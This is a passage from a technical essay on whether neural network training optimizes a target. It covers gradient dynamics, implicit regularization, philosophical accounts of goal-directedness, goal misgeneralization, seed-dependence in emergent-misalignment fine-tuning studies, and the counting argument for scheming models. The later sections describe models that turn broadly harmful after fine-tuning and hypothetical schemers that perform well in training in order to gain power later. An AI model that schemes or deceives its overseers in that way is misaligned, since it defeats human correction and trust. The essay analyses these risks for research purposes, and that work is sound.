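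The argument fails on the path between start and finish. As the two-weight run goes from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), the loss falls from 0.490 to 0.281, but the gradient's length grows from 0.14 to 0.53. ($G$ grows as well, from 0.20 to 0.75.) The length keeps growing until about (0.58, 0.58), and by then more than half of the initial loss is gone. In general, under gradient flow,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2 = -\,\nabla L^\top H\,\nabla L ,$$

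where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient grows whenever the loss curves downwards along it. Harris was right that the size of the update is proportional to the size of the gradient, but its direction is the one that lowers the loss fastest. The direction that lowers $\frac12\|\nabla L\|^2$ fastest is $-H\nabla L$, and following it from (0.1, 0.1) leads to the origin, where the loss is ½.

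Newton's method, which rescales each step by the inverse of $H$, fits Harris's description much better. A single Newton step from (0.1, 0.1) lands at about (−0.002, −0.002), almost exactly on the saddle.

Judging an objective only by where the process ends gives no reason to prefer $G$ to the loss, since both finish below their starting values. A commenter suggested simply speaking of stable equilibria, and Harris called the objection reasonable. He later told Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the essay for a newsletter, that the stated form of the objective was wrong and that he was working on a correction. After that, he wrote that he disagreed with around 20% of the essay but considered it a decent first attempt.

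### Saddles and stable traps

Flint's requirement that a run recover after a disturbance excludes some points where the gradient is zero. In the two-weight network, a run exactly at the origin stays there, but almost any push makes the sum of the weights nonzero and sends the run to one of the two branches. The target set therefore excludes this saddle, and "zero gradient" is too broad a description of where training robustly converges.

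However, the test can require many steps. A run started at $(10^{-6}, 10^{-6})$ with a step size of 0.01 takes about 1,300 steps to reach (0.5, 0.5), and for most of that time it appears to have converged to the saddle.

Stable local minima pass the test even if their loss is high. The switched-off ReLU neuron stays off after any push smaller than $u$'s distance from zero. Recovery at Safran and Shamir's end points follows from their proof that each lies inside a small ball whose entire surface has higher loss than its centre. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so a run pushed from the centre to a nearby point with lower loss than the surface cannot leave the ball. The balls have a radius below two millionths, so the proof covers only minute pushes. The true basins must be far larger, because random starts regularly fall into them.

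Whether a poor minimum counts as a robust end point depends on the size of the perturbations, because a larger one may carry a run over the surrounding ridge into a deeper valley. An experimenter who saw only stuck runs and perturbed them only slightly would find that they reliably return to a loss well above zero, so convergence alone can't disqualify a poor minimum.

### Flat and small-norm solutions

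A third candidate keeps the loss as the main objective and adds a preference among solutions with equally low loss. Researchers call this preference implicit regularization because it acts like an extra penalty that isn't written into the loss. The usual suggestions are that training favours small weights or flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction.

Step size alone can produce a preference for flatness. At a solution of the two-weight network the sharpness is $a^2+b^2$, so gradient descent can settle only where this is below $2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.4 the limit is 5, but the minimum at (3, 1/3) has a sharpness of about 9.1. A run started near it, at (3, 0.34), overshoots by more on each step, and its loss climbs from 0.0002 to about 7.6. After about ten steps it settles near (−0.84, −1.19), where the sharpness is 2.1. The final loss alone would not show why the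 run left its first valley.

In larger networks the sharpness usually hovers near the limit of $2/\eta$. The central flow, a proposed description of this behavior, is gradient flow on the loss restricted to the region where the sharpness is below $2/\eta$. Its original derivation was heuristic, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives it as a formal limit of gradient descent, assuming that the weights move along a steep-sided valley. Under this description, flatness is a constraint, and nothing pushes the weights toward solutions flatter than the constraint requires.

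Random batches add another effect. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, start from earlier results that stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate approximately minimizes

$$F(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_B\|\nabla L_B(\theta)\|^2 ,$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a random batch $B$. Small gradients thus return as a minor term next to the loss. With full batches the extra term is zero at every minimum, so it can't favour one over another. With small batches, individual gradients can be large even where their average vanishes, and the term favours solutions at which they fluctuate least.

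Suppose the right output in the two-weight network varies randomly around 1 with variance $s^2$, and each batch has one example. On the curve $ab=1$ the extra term is $\frac{\eta}{4}s^2(a^2+b^2)$, which is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the flattest solutions and the ones with the smallest weights. Each step multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by about $1-\eta^2s^2$ on average. With a step size of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this difference halves about every 28,000 steps. Noise therefore slowly undoes a push along the curve that noiseless gradient flow would leave in place.

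With several outputs, a solution with low fluctuation is not always flat. Xu and colleagues solved the case of deep linear networks exactly, measuring sharpness by the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Minimizing $F$ selects the flattest solution only if the noise is equal in all outputs. For a two-layer network that learns to copy two independent inputs, with ten times as much noise in one output as in the other, their formula gives a solution about 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest one. In experiments with several nonlinear architectures, including transformers, more unequal noise also led to sharper solutions. When they switched a linear network from random batches to the full data, the sharpening stopped.

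They suggest that this could help explain why sharpness rises in language models, where some words are far more predictable than others. Their theory assumes small learning rates and does not cover the edge of stability. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* reviews other work that links flatter minima to better performance on new data, but that link doesn't establish that training favours flat minima in general.

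A preference for small weights can also come entirely from the starting point. For the network $wx+vx^2$ and its single training example, gradient flow from $w=v=0$ goes to (½, ½), the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights. If someone then adds 0.5 to $w$, training moves to (0.75, 0.25), which also has zero loss but larger weights, and stays there. The loss always has the same slope in $w$ and $v$, so training changes both weights equally and never restores the original difference between them.

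### Telling the objectives apart

When runs end with both a low loss and a small gradient, their end points are consistent with all three candidate objectives. Measurements during training count against a small gradient as the objective, because the gradient often has to grow before it can shrink. Perturbations also count against it, because runs pushed off a saddle move away from it even though the gradient there is small. This leaves a process that lowers the loss locally until no small change lowers it further. With small enough steps, training converges robustly to such points in both narrow and wide networks. The finding that these points also have a low loss is separate and applies to particular architectures, initializations and data.

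If $g$ is an increasing function, gradient flow on $g(L)$ has velocity $-g'(L)\nabla L$, so it follows the same path as gradient flow on $L$ at a different speed. We therefore still can't tell from the paths and end points whether training minimizes the loss, its square or its logarithm.

To detect a preference among low-loss solutions, an experimenter has to keep training after the loss has levelled off, push the weights along the set of solutions, and see whether they drift back. The result can change with the batch size, the learning rate and the noise in the data, and a short run will not reveal a drift that takes tens of thousands of steps to halve the displacement. An added preference for flat or small-norm solutions is therefore a property of a particular training setup over a particular length of time, and it can differ between setups with the same loss function.

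## Criteria for preferring one target set to another

A finished training run fits many target sets at once, from its exact final weights to the whole region of low loss. This invites the objection that if anyone can draw a suitable target set around any outcome, then whether something is an optimizing system depends on who describes it, not on the system. *Defining optimization* compares this to the argument that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. Dovetail does not consider the objection serious, but expects a good definition to answer it.

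Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can attribute a goal to any system with outputs, so an observer must first decide which goals count as meaningful. One can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has a mathematical version of this problem, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

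### Marbles, pendulums and a cat

Philosophers and engineers faced this problem in the 1940s and 1950s, when self-correcting machines such as heat-seeking missiles were becoming common. Norbert Wiener and two co-authors, and later the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, tried to explain goals purely in terms of behaviour and mechanism. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes the resulting theory, in which a system is goal-directed if it is both plastic and persistent. It is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting positions or by different routes, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range. Flint's basin of attraction corresponds to plasticity and his clause about perturbations to persistence, so the objections to the older theory also apply to his definition.

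Bedau calls one of these objections the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after a push, but few people would say that it has a goal. Dovetail accepts such cases as dull optimizers. Nagel conceded that if they counted as goal-directed, the concept would cover nearly every process and become superfluous.

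Nagel therefore added a condition, that independent variables must govern the system. Bedau goes through several readings of it and finds counterexamples to each:

- If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length changes with the temperature.
- If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies.
- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes a real goal-directed system. In mammals, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, but each responds separately to the concentration.
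- If the disturbances must be independent of the restoring forces, most real goal-directed systems fail, because they work by matching one to the other.

Longer causal chains don't make a system goal-directed either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose rubber band responds to the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it still has no goal. If Bedau is right, the billion weights of a language model do not by themselves make its training more goal-directed than the marble. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) instead defines a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium. That definition would exclude the marble at rest and might admit a computer that draws power throughout training, but it gives no way to choose a target set for the weights.

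A second objection concerns failure. In Israel Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat may be after a mouse, but its crouching is consistent with other goals. It would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go for a bowl of cream. As Tugby points out, a cat that was after the mouse might abandon it if its owner offered salmon. One could add the proviso that no obstacle gets in the way, but if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, it only means that the outcome will occur unless something stops it.

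A single run that ends at (1, 1) leaves the same ambiguity, since the target set could be the point, the branch or the whole curve $ab = 1$. Experimenters can test these options by repeating the run with new starts, pushes and data. They have to specify the pushes in advance, because otherwise the claim could reduce to "training returns after every push that does not prevent it from returning", which is true of any process.

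Such tests eliminate some target sets, but several usually survive. Five criteria might help to choose among these.

### The smallest set that almost all starts reach

The dynamics could determine the target. *On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) defines the likely limit set as the smallest closed set that trajectories approach from all starting points except a set of zero volume. For the two-weight network under gradient flow, with a required product of 1, this is the whole curve $ab = 1$. Trajectories that start on the line $a + b = 0$ don't approach the curve, but the line has zero area. Every stretch of the curve must be included because trajectories from a region of positive area converge to it.

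This definition needs no loss cutoff, and it avoids the problem with measuring size because it depends only on whether a volume is zero or positive. A uniform distribution over a square and a normal distribution over the plane therefore give the same result for which stretches of the curve inside the square count.

The drawback of Milnor's set is that very rare outcomes count as much as common ones. If the initial weights come from a standard normal distribution, about 93% of runs end where both weights have absolute values between ½ and 2, but Milnor's set extends to infinity to include the rest. Looking for a smallest set that attracts a positive area of starting points does not work either, because each half of any arc of the curve still attracts a positive area. *Attractor* (Milnor, 2006) gives a similar example, a map that moves every point of the plane straight onto the horizontal axis.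 The axis is the global attracting set, but it contains no minimal attracting set.

Milnor's definition also does not require recovery from a perturbation. In one of his examples, a point on a circle moves at each step from angle $\theta$ to $\theta + \sin^2\theta$. It only moves forward and converges to 0 or $\pi$. Each attracts half of all starting points, but a slight push forward from 0 sends the point on to $\pi$. Only the set containing both points passes Flint's test, so his clause about perturbations is not redundant for attractors of this kind.

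With finite steps, the set shrinks to the part of the curve where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. At a step size of 0.5, (1, 1) remains in the set, but (2, 0.5) drops out because its sharpness is slightly above this limit. In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024) prove that linear networks with squared error have a critical step size above which gradient descent fails to converge from almost all starting points. For the two-weight network, the critical step size is 1, and the set is empty at any larger step size.

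The algorithm also matters. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes a run that was approaching a minimum under full-batch gradient descent. When the experimenters switched to random batches, the weights left that minimum and converged to another with a slightly lower test error. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold of Flat Minima*, analyse a class of problems in which even the flattest minima form a continuous family rather than isolated points.

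For a real network, Milnor's set may therefore leave out many low-loss weights that are too sharp for the step size or the noise. It can also include weights with high loss, because the criterion depends on where training goes and not on the loss there. In the network with a single ReLU neuron, 5/8 of starts end with the neuron switched off, so those end points belong to the set.

### Outcomes that stay equivalent

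If two networks count as the same outcome, one might expect them to remain the same after identical further training. Let $\Phi$ be one training step. A coarse-graining $c$ is closed under the dynamics if

$$c(\theta) = c(\theta') \;\Rightarrow\; c(\Phi(\theta)) = c(\Phi(\theta')).$$

A closed coarse-graining lets one predict the next class from the present class alone. Grouping each network with its reordered copies gives a closed coarse-graining because gradient descent is equivariant under reordering.

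Networks with the same function do not. Let $z = ab$ be the product in the two-weight network and $y$ the right output for the input 1. Under gradient flow,

$$\dot z = -(a^2 + b^2)(z - y).$$

The settings (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both return their input unchanged. If the correct output changes from 1 to 2, the product of the first pair begins to rise at a rate of 2, and the product of the second at a rate of 4.25.

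Both products eventually reach 2, but the difference can become permanent if the network has another parameter. Suppose we add a term to make the function $abx + vx^2$, start with $v = 0$, and retrain both networks to return 2 for the input 1. The first ends at about $1.73x + 0.27x^2$ and the second at about $1.82x + 0.18x^2$. Both networks returned 2 for the input 2 before retraining, but afterwards they return about 4.55 and 4.35.

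Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, study when a coarser variable follows a law of its own. For the two-weight network, they use the conserved difference $h = a^2 - b^2$ to rewrite the equation as

$$\dot z = -\sqrt{h^2 + 4z^2}\,(z - y).$$

For the two settings, $h$ is 0 and 3.75, so the rates are 2 and 4.25. The pair $(z, h)$ is therefore closed, but it hardly simplifies anything, because it determines both weights up to a simultaneous change of sign.

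If the starting weights are known, $h$ is a fixed number and the product alone is enough. Marcotte and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks of any depth, for a dense set of starting points. In a two-layer network, the coarser variable consists of the products of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which is more detailed than the network's function.

Even when the initialization is known, a network's current function usually does not determine how training changes it. Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, considers two-layer linear networks with more hidden neurons than inputs or outputs. The function of such a network is the product of its two weight matrices. If the network has more than one input or output, then under any continuous random initialization there is zero probability that the current product determines its own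 evolution for every possible loss. Tao does not rule out a law for the product that holds approximately, or exactly for a particular loss.

Closure favours identical weights and reordered copies as targets, but runs from different seeds do not reach them. Closure cannot be the only criterion, because the rule that treats all weight settings as the same also satisfies it.

### Sets that move with the data

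In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a different target set and leaves it just as robust. A few changes to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a new place, but no such change makes a ball roll to a different point in its valley. A tree is in between, because changing its target set would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

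Training is easy to retarget by changing the data. In the two-weight network, changing the right output from 1 to 2 moves the zero-loss curve from $ab = 1$ to $ab = 2$. A run with $h = a^2 - b^2 = 3.75$ ends at (2, 0.5) with the first output and at about (2.15, 0.93) with the second. The data determine the product $ab$, and the initial weights determine $h$. Marcotte and colleagues note that conserved quantities of this kind are the same for every data set. If a target should consist of what the data control, it should exclude $h$, even though we can predict $h$ perfectly from the start.

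Retargeting also exposes some poor minima that a recovery test would accept. For example, a switched-off ReLU neuron returns to its high-loss state after a small push, but it outputs 0 whatever the correct output is. Other poor minima are harder to exclude. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, the neurons of stuck networks settle around the teacher's neurons, so changing the teacher would move these minima.

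However, changes to settings other than the data also move the end points. Raising the step size from 0.4 to 0.5 removes (2, 0.5) from the set of stable solutions. An experimenter who treats the data as the control and the step size as a detail has already decided that the target is about fitting the data. Changing the training data can also change the network's outputs for inputs outside that data. Starting from $w = v = 0$, the network $wx + vx^2$ learns $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 x^2$ if it is trained to output 1 for the input 1, and $x + x^2$ if it is trained to output 2. Its output for the input 2 rises from 3 to 6. Retargeting therefore gives good reason to ignore flat directions of the loss, but it does not decide between "fits the data" and "computes this function" as the target.

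### The description that predicts most

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing them bit by bit. He also held that treating a system as an agent is justified when doing so is useful for predicting it. Abel and colleagues suggest that the second idea could become a rule for choosing between frames, based on their predictive or explanatory power. Brevity alone would not be enough, since a reward of zero for everything is very brief but predicts nothing.

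For target sets, one can put a number on the gain. Suppose a share $p$ of initial weight settings lies in the target and a share $q$ of runs ends there. Compared with a code based only on the initial distribution, knowing this saves on average

$$q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

bits per run when recording where the runs ended. In the two-weight network with normally distributed initial weights, the set with a loss of at most 0.005 saves about 5.2 bits. The disc of radius 0.1 around (1, 1) saves only 0.7, because most runs miss it, and the whole plane saves nothing. A stricter loss cutoff saves more as long as runs still meet it, so the criterion also recommends a cutoff: the strictest one that training reliably reaches.

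For image classifiers, a target defined by accuracy can predict a new network's answers about as well as one defined by the function another run learned. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, the correct labels predicted about 90% of a new network's answers, and another trained network's answers predicted 89.4%. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments with fine-tuned language models, the reference labels predicted about 84% of a network's answers, while another network's answers predicted about 93%. The gap arose because the networks shared many mistakes, which a target defined by the function captures but one defined by accuracy misses.

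The shortest full description of a trained network is often the training program, its data and the seed, rather than a target set. With deterministic arithmetic, these reproduce every weight exactly. A target set is useful to someone who does not know the seed, or who wants a prediction without repeating the training. The best description therefore depends on what the predictor already knows and how much computation they can do.

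### The purpose of the question

People compare training runs for different reasons. An auditor who wants to confirm that a company trained a model as it claims may need identical weights. An engineer who plans to average two networks needs the loss to stay low along the straight line between them. A company that replaces a model with a retrained copy may need the copy to give the same answers to its customers' questions. A researcher who compares learning rates may need to look only at the loss.

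Bedau has three objections to letting human interest decide what is goal-directed. Goal-directed systems could not exist without humans. Undiscovered organisms would have no goals, because nobody takes an interest in them. And a person who cares whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal. These objections are strong against the claim that interest creates goals, but much weaker against using a purpose to choose which convergence question to ask, because the purpose does not determine the answer. For example, someone who wants a classifier to recognize objects can make that the target, then find that training on Lubana and colleagues' images, which have boxes planted in them, does not reach it.

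A designer's intentions do not change what a weapon pursues, and the older literature also has an example of this gap between intention and behaviour. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark that a weapon could be organized to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

Bedau's own solution is to require that the behaviour benefit something with interests, such as an animal or a person. A creature might use an organ built like a marble in a bowl to keep its balance. The marble would move exactly as it does in an ordinary bowl, but the organ would be part of a goal-directed system. Applied to training, this requirement favours low loss or a useful function as the target over a particular order of the neurons, since few people benefit from the order. But two identical runs could then differ in goal-directedness because one network is used in a medical device and the other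 is deleted. The requirement does not help predict where either run ends, whatever its merits as an account of purpose.

### Agreements and conflicts

Purpose can favour any target. For the two-weight network, the other four criteria give these results:

| Target set | Smallest set reached from almost all starts | Members stay equivalent in later training | Moves with the data | Bits saved per run |
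|---|---|---|---|---|
| The point (1, 1) | No | Yes | Partly, since the start also matters | 0.7, within a distance of 0.1 |
| The curve $ab = 1$ | Yes | No | Yes | Increases with precision |
| Loss of at most 0.005 | No, it is larger than necessary | No | Yes | 5.2 |
| The whole plane | No | Yes | No | 0 |

Three criteria support choosing the curve as the target set, and only closure counts against it. The three agree partly because, in this example, the curve is both the set of zero-loss weights and the set of weights that compute one particular function. In larger networks these sets differ. Milnor's criterion then includes traps that retargeting may exclude, and compression can favour defining the target by either accuracy or function, depending on the inputs.

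The conflict with closure is deeper, and no choice of target removes it. For runs from many seeds to reach the same target, the target has to ignore most of the differences between the trained networks, but some of those differences affect how the networks respond to further training. An experimenter can reduce the conflict by using a coarse target to judge convergence and the full weights to predict later training.

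### Temperature and species

The triviality objection is right that one can always find a target set that fits the outcome after seeing it. Choosing one that fits beforehand is much harder, and even an arbitrary choice can fail the test. Suppose someone arbitrarily picks a range and claims that training the two-weight network brings $a$ to between 3 and 3.1. About 0.04% of normally distributed starting points lie in that range, and about 0.03% of runs end there, so the claim is false.

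Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible. One reply is that many respectable scientific claims also depend on a description. The temperature of a glass of water leaves out the position of every molecule, but describing the water differently doesn't change how hot it is. Temperature also does well on the criteria above, because it is a very short description and predicts which way heat will flow between two bodies without information about their individual molecules.

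The comparison with temperature supports the claim that a result can depend on a description without being subjective, but it does not show that training has an equally good description. Loss and function are useful summaries of a network, but two networks that match in both can respond differently when trained on the same new data.

Biological species are a closer comparison. Biologists group organisms by whether they interbreed, by ancestry or by anatomy. These groupings mostly coincide but sometimes conflict, and the interbreeding criterion can't classify organisms that reproduce asexually. Two biologists can agree on whether two populations interbreed and still disagree about whether they are one species. Similarly, two researchers can agree on the losses of the image classifiers that placed the trucks differently, and on which categories lie next to each other, but disagree about whether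 those classifiers converged to the same outcome.

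## From robust training to the goals of a trained model

It is tempting to draw a conclusion about a trained model's goals from the robustness of its training:

1. Training reaches low loss from nearly every seed.
2. A model can reach low loss only if its behaviour serves some goal G.
3. So training produces a model that pursues G from nearly every seed.

Experiments support the first premise for many standard networks. The second is true only if it is limited to the training data. If the same actions serve G and another goal H on every training input, then models that pursue H also have low loss. The low-loss set contains both kinds of model, so training that reliably reaches this set could produce either.

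A well-known early example comes from reinforcement learning, where training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. This is called goal misgeneralization: a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem.

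### A coin and two weights

A model with two weights shows how a seed can determine the goal. An agent stands in a corridor, gives each end a score, and walks to the end with the higher score. The score is

$$s = a\,c + b\,r ,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the coin is at that end and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is 1 for the right end and 0 for the left. Training teaches the agent to score the end with the coin as 1 and the other end as 0. If the coin is always on the right, the left end scores 0 whatever the weights are, and the loss is $\frac12(a+b-1)^2$.

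Every pair of weights with $a + b = 1$ has zero loss. As in the network $wx + vx^2$, gradient flow keeps the difference between the weights, $a - b$, constant. Suppose someone moves the coin to the left end after training. That end scores $a$ and the empty right end scores $b$, so the agent walks to the coin only if $a > b$. Every run reaches zero loss, but if the two initial weights are independent draws from the same distribution, half of all seeds produce an agent that follows the coin and half produce one that goes right.

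A premise about inductive bias would repair the inference: of the runs that reach low loss, nearly all end at models that pursue G. If a share $1-\varepsilon$ of runs reaches low loss and a share $1-\delta$ of those runs produces a model that pursues G, then the share that does both is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-\delta).$$

Evidence of robust convergence to low loss shows only that $\varepsilon$ is small. In the corridor, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\delta$ is ½.

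A strong inductive bias can favour the wrong goal. Suppose the input for the right end is 3 instead of 1, as if the position were easier to see than the coin. The loss is now $\frac12(a+3b-1)^2$, and gradient flow from $a=b=0$ ends at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$. With the coin on the left, the coin's end scores 0.1 and the empty right end scores 0.9. If the initial weights come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, only about one seed in 80,000 produces an agent that walks to the coin, so training now converges robustly to the wrong goal.

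Changing the data can also repair the inference, because it can remove models with other goals from the low-loss set. Return to the version in which both inputs are 1, and put the coin on the left in 2% of the training levels. The average loss becomes

$$L = 0.495\,(a+b-1)^2 + 0.005\,(a-b-1)^2 .$$

Only $a = 1$, $b = 0$ now has zero loss, and any agent with a loss below 0.005 walks to the coin. A cutoff of 0.01 still includes some agents that go right instead. Training also corrects the sum of the weights 99 times as fast as their difference. A run that starts at $a = -0.25$ and $b = 0.25$ lowers its loss from 0.51 to 0.009 in 5 units of time, but the agent keeps going right until about time 20. So even when the data distinguish the two goals, a run can look finished while the agent is still going right.

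### Goals and identical behaviour

Grouping trained networks by the goal they pursue is another way to coarse-grain them. Belrose and Pope hold that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario. If so, networks that differ only in the order of their neurons have the same goal, because they compute the same function. The reordered copies therefore add nothing to the variety of goals that training can produce.

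This holds on any account of goals based only on behaviour, provided the copies are in the same circumstances. That condition is needed because, as Belrose and Pope acknowledge, an agent's goals may also depend on its surroundings. Networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training, as rescaled copies do, and may then acquire different goals.

Different functions can share a goal, since two agents may both head for the coin by different routes. Having the same goal is therefore a weaker condition than being the same function. But two models can give the same outputs on the training data and still have different goals, as the corridor example shows.

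Belrose and Pope defend what they call goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. They contrast it with goal realism, which holds that a goal inside the system explains its behaviour. One of their examples comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where nearly all black dots are flies, both targets lead to the same snaps. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which of the two the frog aims at, and he concluded that natural selection could not account for that fact. Belrose and Pope reply that goals have no such precise content, and that selection or training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

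Reductionism removes the puzzle when two supposed goals never lead to different behaviour. It doesn't remove it in the coin example, because the two agents walk to opposite ends of the level when someone moves the coin. Whether this difference matters depends on how likely levels with a moved coin are after training.

### Two seeds of a misaligned model

Experiments on emergent misalignment give some evidence on whether real training runs differ in this way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The code examples do not specify how the model should answer those questions, so runs could fit the training data equally well and still answer them differently.

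In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and another, for comparison, on secure code. Both versions then completed 240 sentences three times each. When a sentence began with a friend's betrayal, one model described ending the friendship after training on secure code, but an armed confrontation after training on insecure code. Another language model rated every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. They measured emergent misalignment by how much lower the insecure-code version scored on average.

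Two models were significantly misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and six with neither. (The twelfth had only one seed.) For the first five, the gaps between the secure and insecure versions were:

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Difference between seeds | Significant with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 1.36 | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.19 | Both |
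| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.07 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | 0.95 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.66 | Second only |

It would be easy to read the last three rows as proof that the seed decides whether a model becomes misaligned. But each significance test compares one gap with zero, not one seed with the other. For Llama-3.1-70B, the first gap had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the second had one below 0.001. By the usual normal approximation, the first result implies a standard error of about 0.51. If the second gap is equally uncertain, the standard error of their difference is

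$$\sqrt{0.51^2 + 0.51^2} \approx 0.72 .$$

The difference of 1.07 is then about 1.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.14), which is compatible with either a real difference between the seeds or none.

Even when the true effect is the same for both seeds, it is common for only one to come out significant. If a test detects the effect with probability $w$, this happens with probability $2w(1-w)$, which is 50% for $w = 0.5$ and 32% for $w = 0.8$. Two significant results also do not show that the seeds agree. DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as consistent but has the largest difference between seeds in the table. Each gap also compares two fine-tuned models, so a change in the secure version could produce part of the difference.

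Estimating how much misalignment varies between seeds would take many more runs per model, but the results from two seeds suggest that the outcome depends on the model being fine-tuned. The two models with consistent results across seeds both have more than 200 billion weights, and across all models, including GPT-4o, larger ones tended to become more misaligned.

Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning are more direct evidence against the second premise. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code skill with both seeds. It was not yet significantly misaligned, but it was by the end of training. A model that performs almost fully on the training task may therefore be misaligned elsewhere or not.

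When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they fine-tuned became misaligned early in training. The test sentences also concern safety and harm, so the medical data come much closer to determining the answers than the code does. Agreement between runs depends on how closely the training data relate to the test, as it does for ordinary predictions.

### Learning schedules and training data

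Changing the seed is only one way to make training runs end in different places. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach less misaligned solutions by varying the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others cycled it up and down.

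They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest difference in score. This difference was small, and it shrank as they tested the models on more questions, as one would expect if much of it were noise. Across most combinations of models and data, a lower training loss went with more misalignment. In this setting, the loss on the financial advice predicted broad misalignment well, and knowing the schedule improved the prediction little.

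Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the runs reached the same minimum or different minima with the same problem. If the behaviour is the same, this hardly matters for judging the model's goals. They varied schedules but not seeds, and runs with similar schedules could all miss a less misaligned solution elsewhere in the low-loss set.

Their result may be compatible with the finding that models learn to write insecure code well before they become misaligned, because the loss can keep falling after a model has mastered a skill, as the model can become more confident in its answers. The data also differ. Bad financial advice resembles bad medical advice more than it resembles code, and with medical advice, misalignment was hard to separate from the task.

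Runs can also look equally misaligned but differ internally. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that misaligned models converge on a shared direction, a pattern of internal activity that can be removed to make a model behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tests this on two versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the code model's direction from it made it more misaligned. The two versions therefore belong to the same class if we class models by their misaligned answers, but not if we class them by the internal direction behind those answers. Changing only the format of the training data, from requests for advice to coding tasks or the reverse, also lowered misalignment considerably.

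These studies measure answers to questions, which are weaker evidence of a goal than persistent action. A model that writes about revenge in one sentence may not pursue it over a long task.

### Counting schemers

Without a direct measurement, one might estimate how likely a goal is by counting the models that have it. The best-known argument of this kind concerns schemers, which are models that perform well in training because this helps them, or other AI systems, gain power later. Joe Carlsmith set out the argument and his doubts about it in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

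If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which it earns reward, then a model that values the coins themselves will do well, and so will one that values the reward. Both of these goals are fairly specific. A schemer can have almost any long-run goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it expects that behaving well now will help it later. More possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

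This argument grants that training robustly achieves high reward. It concerns where in that target set a run ends, so it offers a substitute for the missing premise about inductive bias. If $T$ is the set of models that do well in training and $S$ the part of it that schemes, the estimate is

$$P(\text{schemer}\mid T) = \frac{\mu(S)}{\mu(T)} ,$$

where $\mu$ measures the size of a set. Carlsmith notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so that one needs such a measure and not a literal count. What he calls the strict counting argument gives every individual model the same weight.

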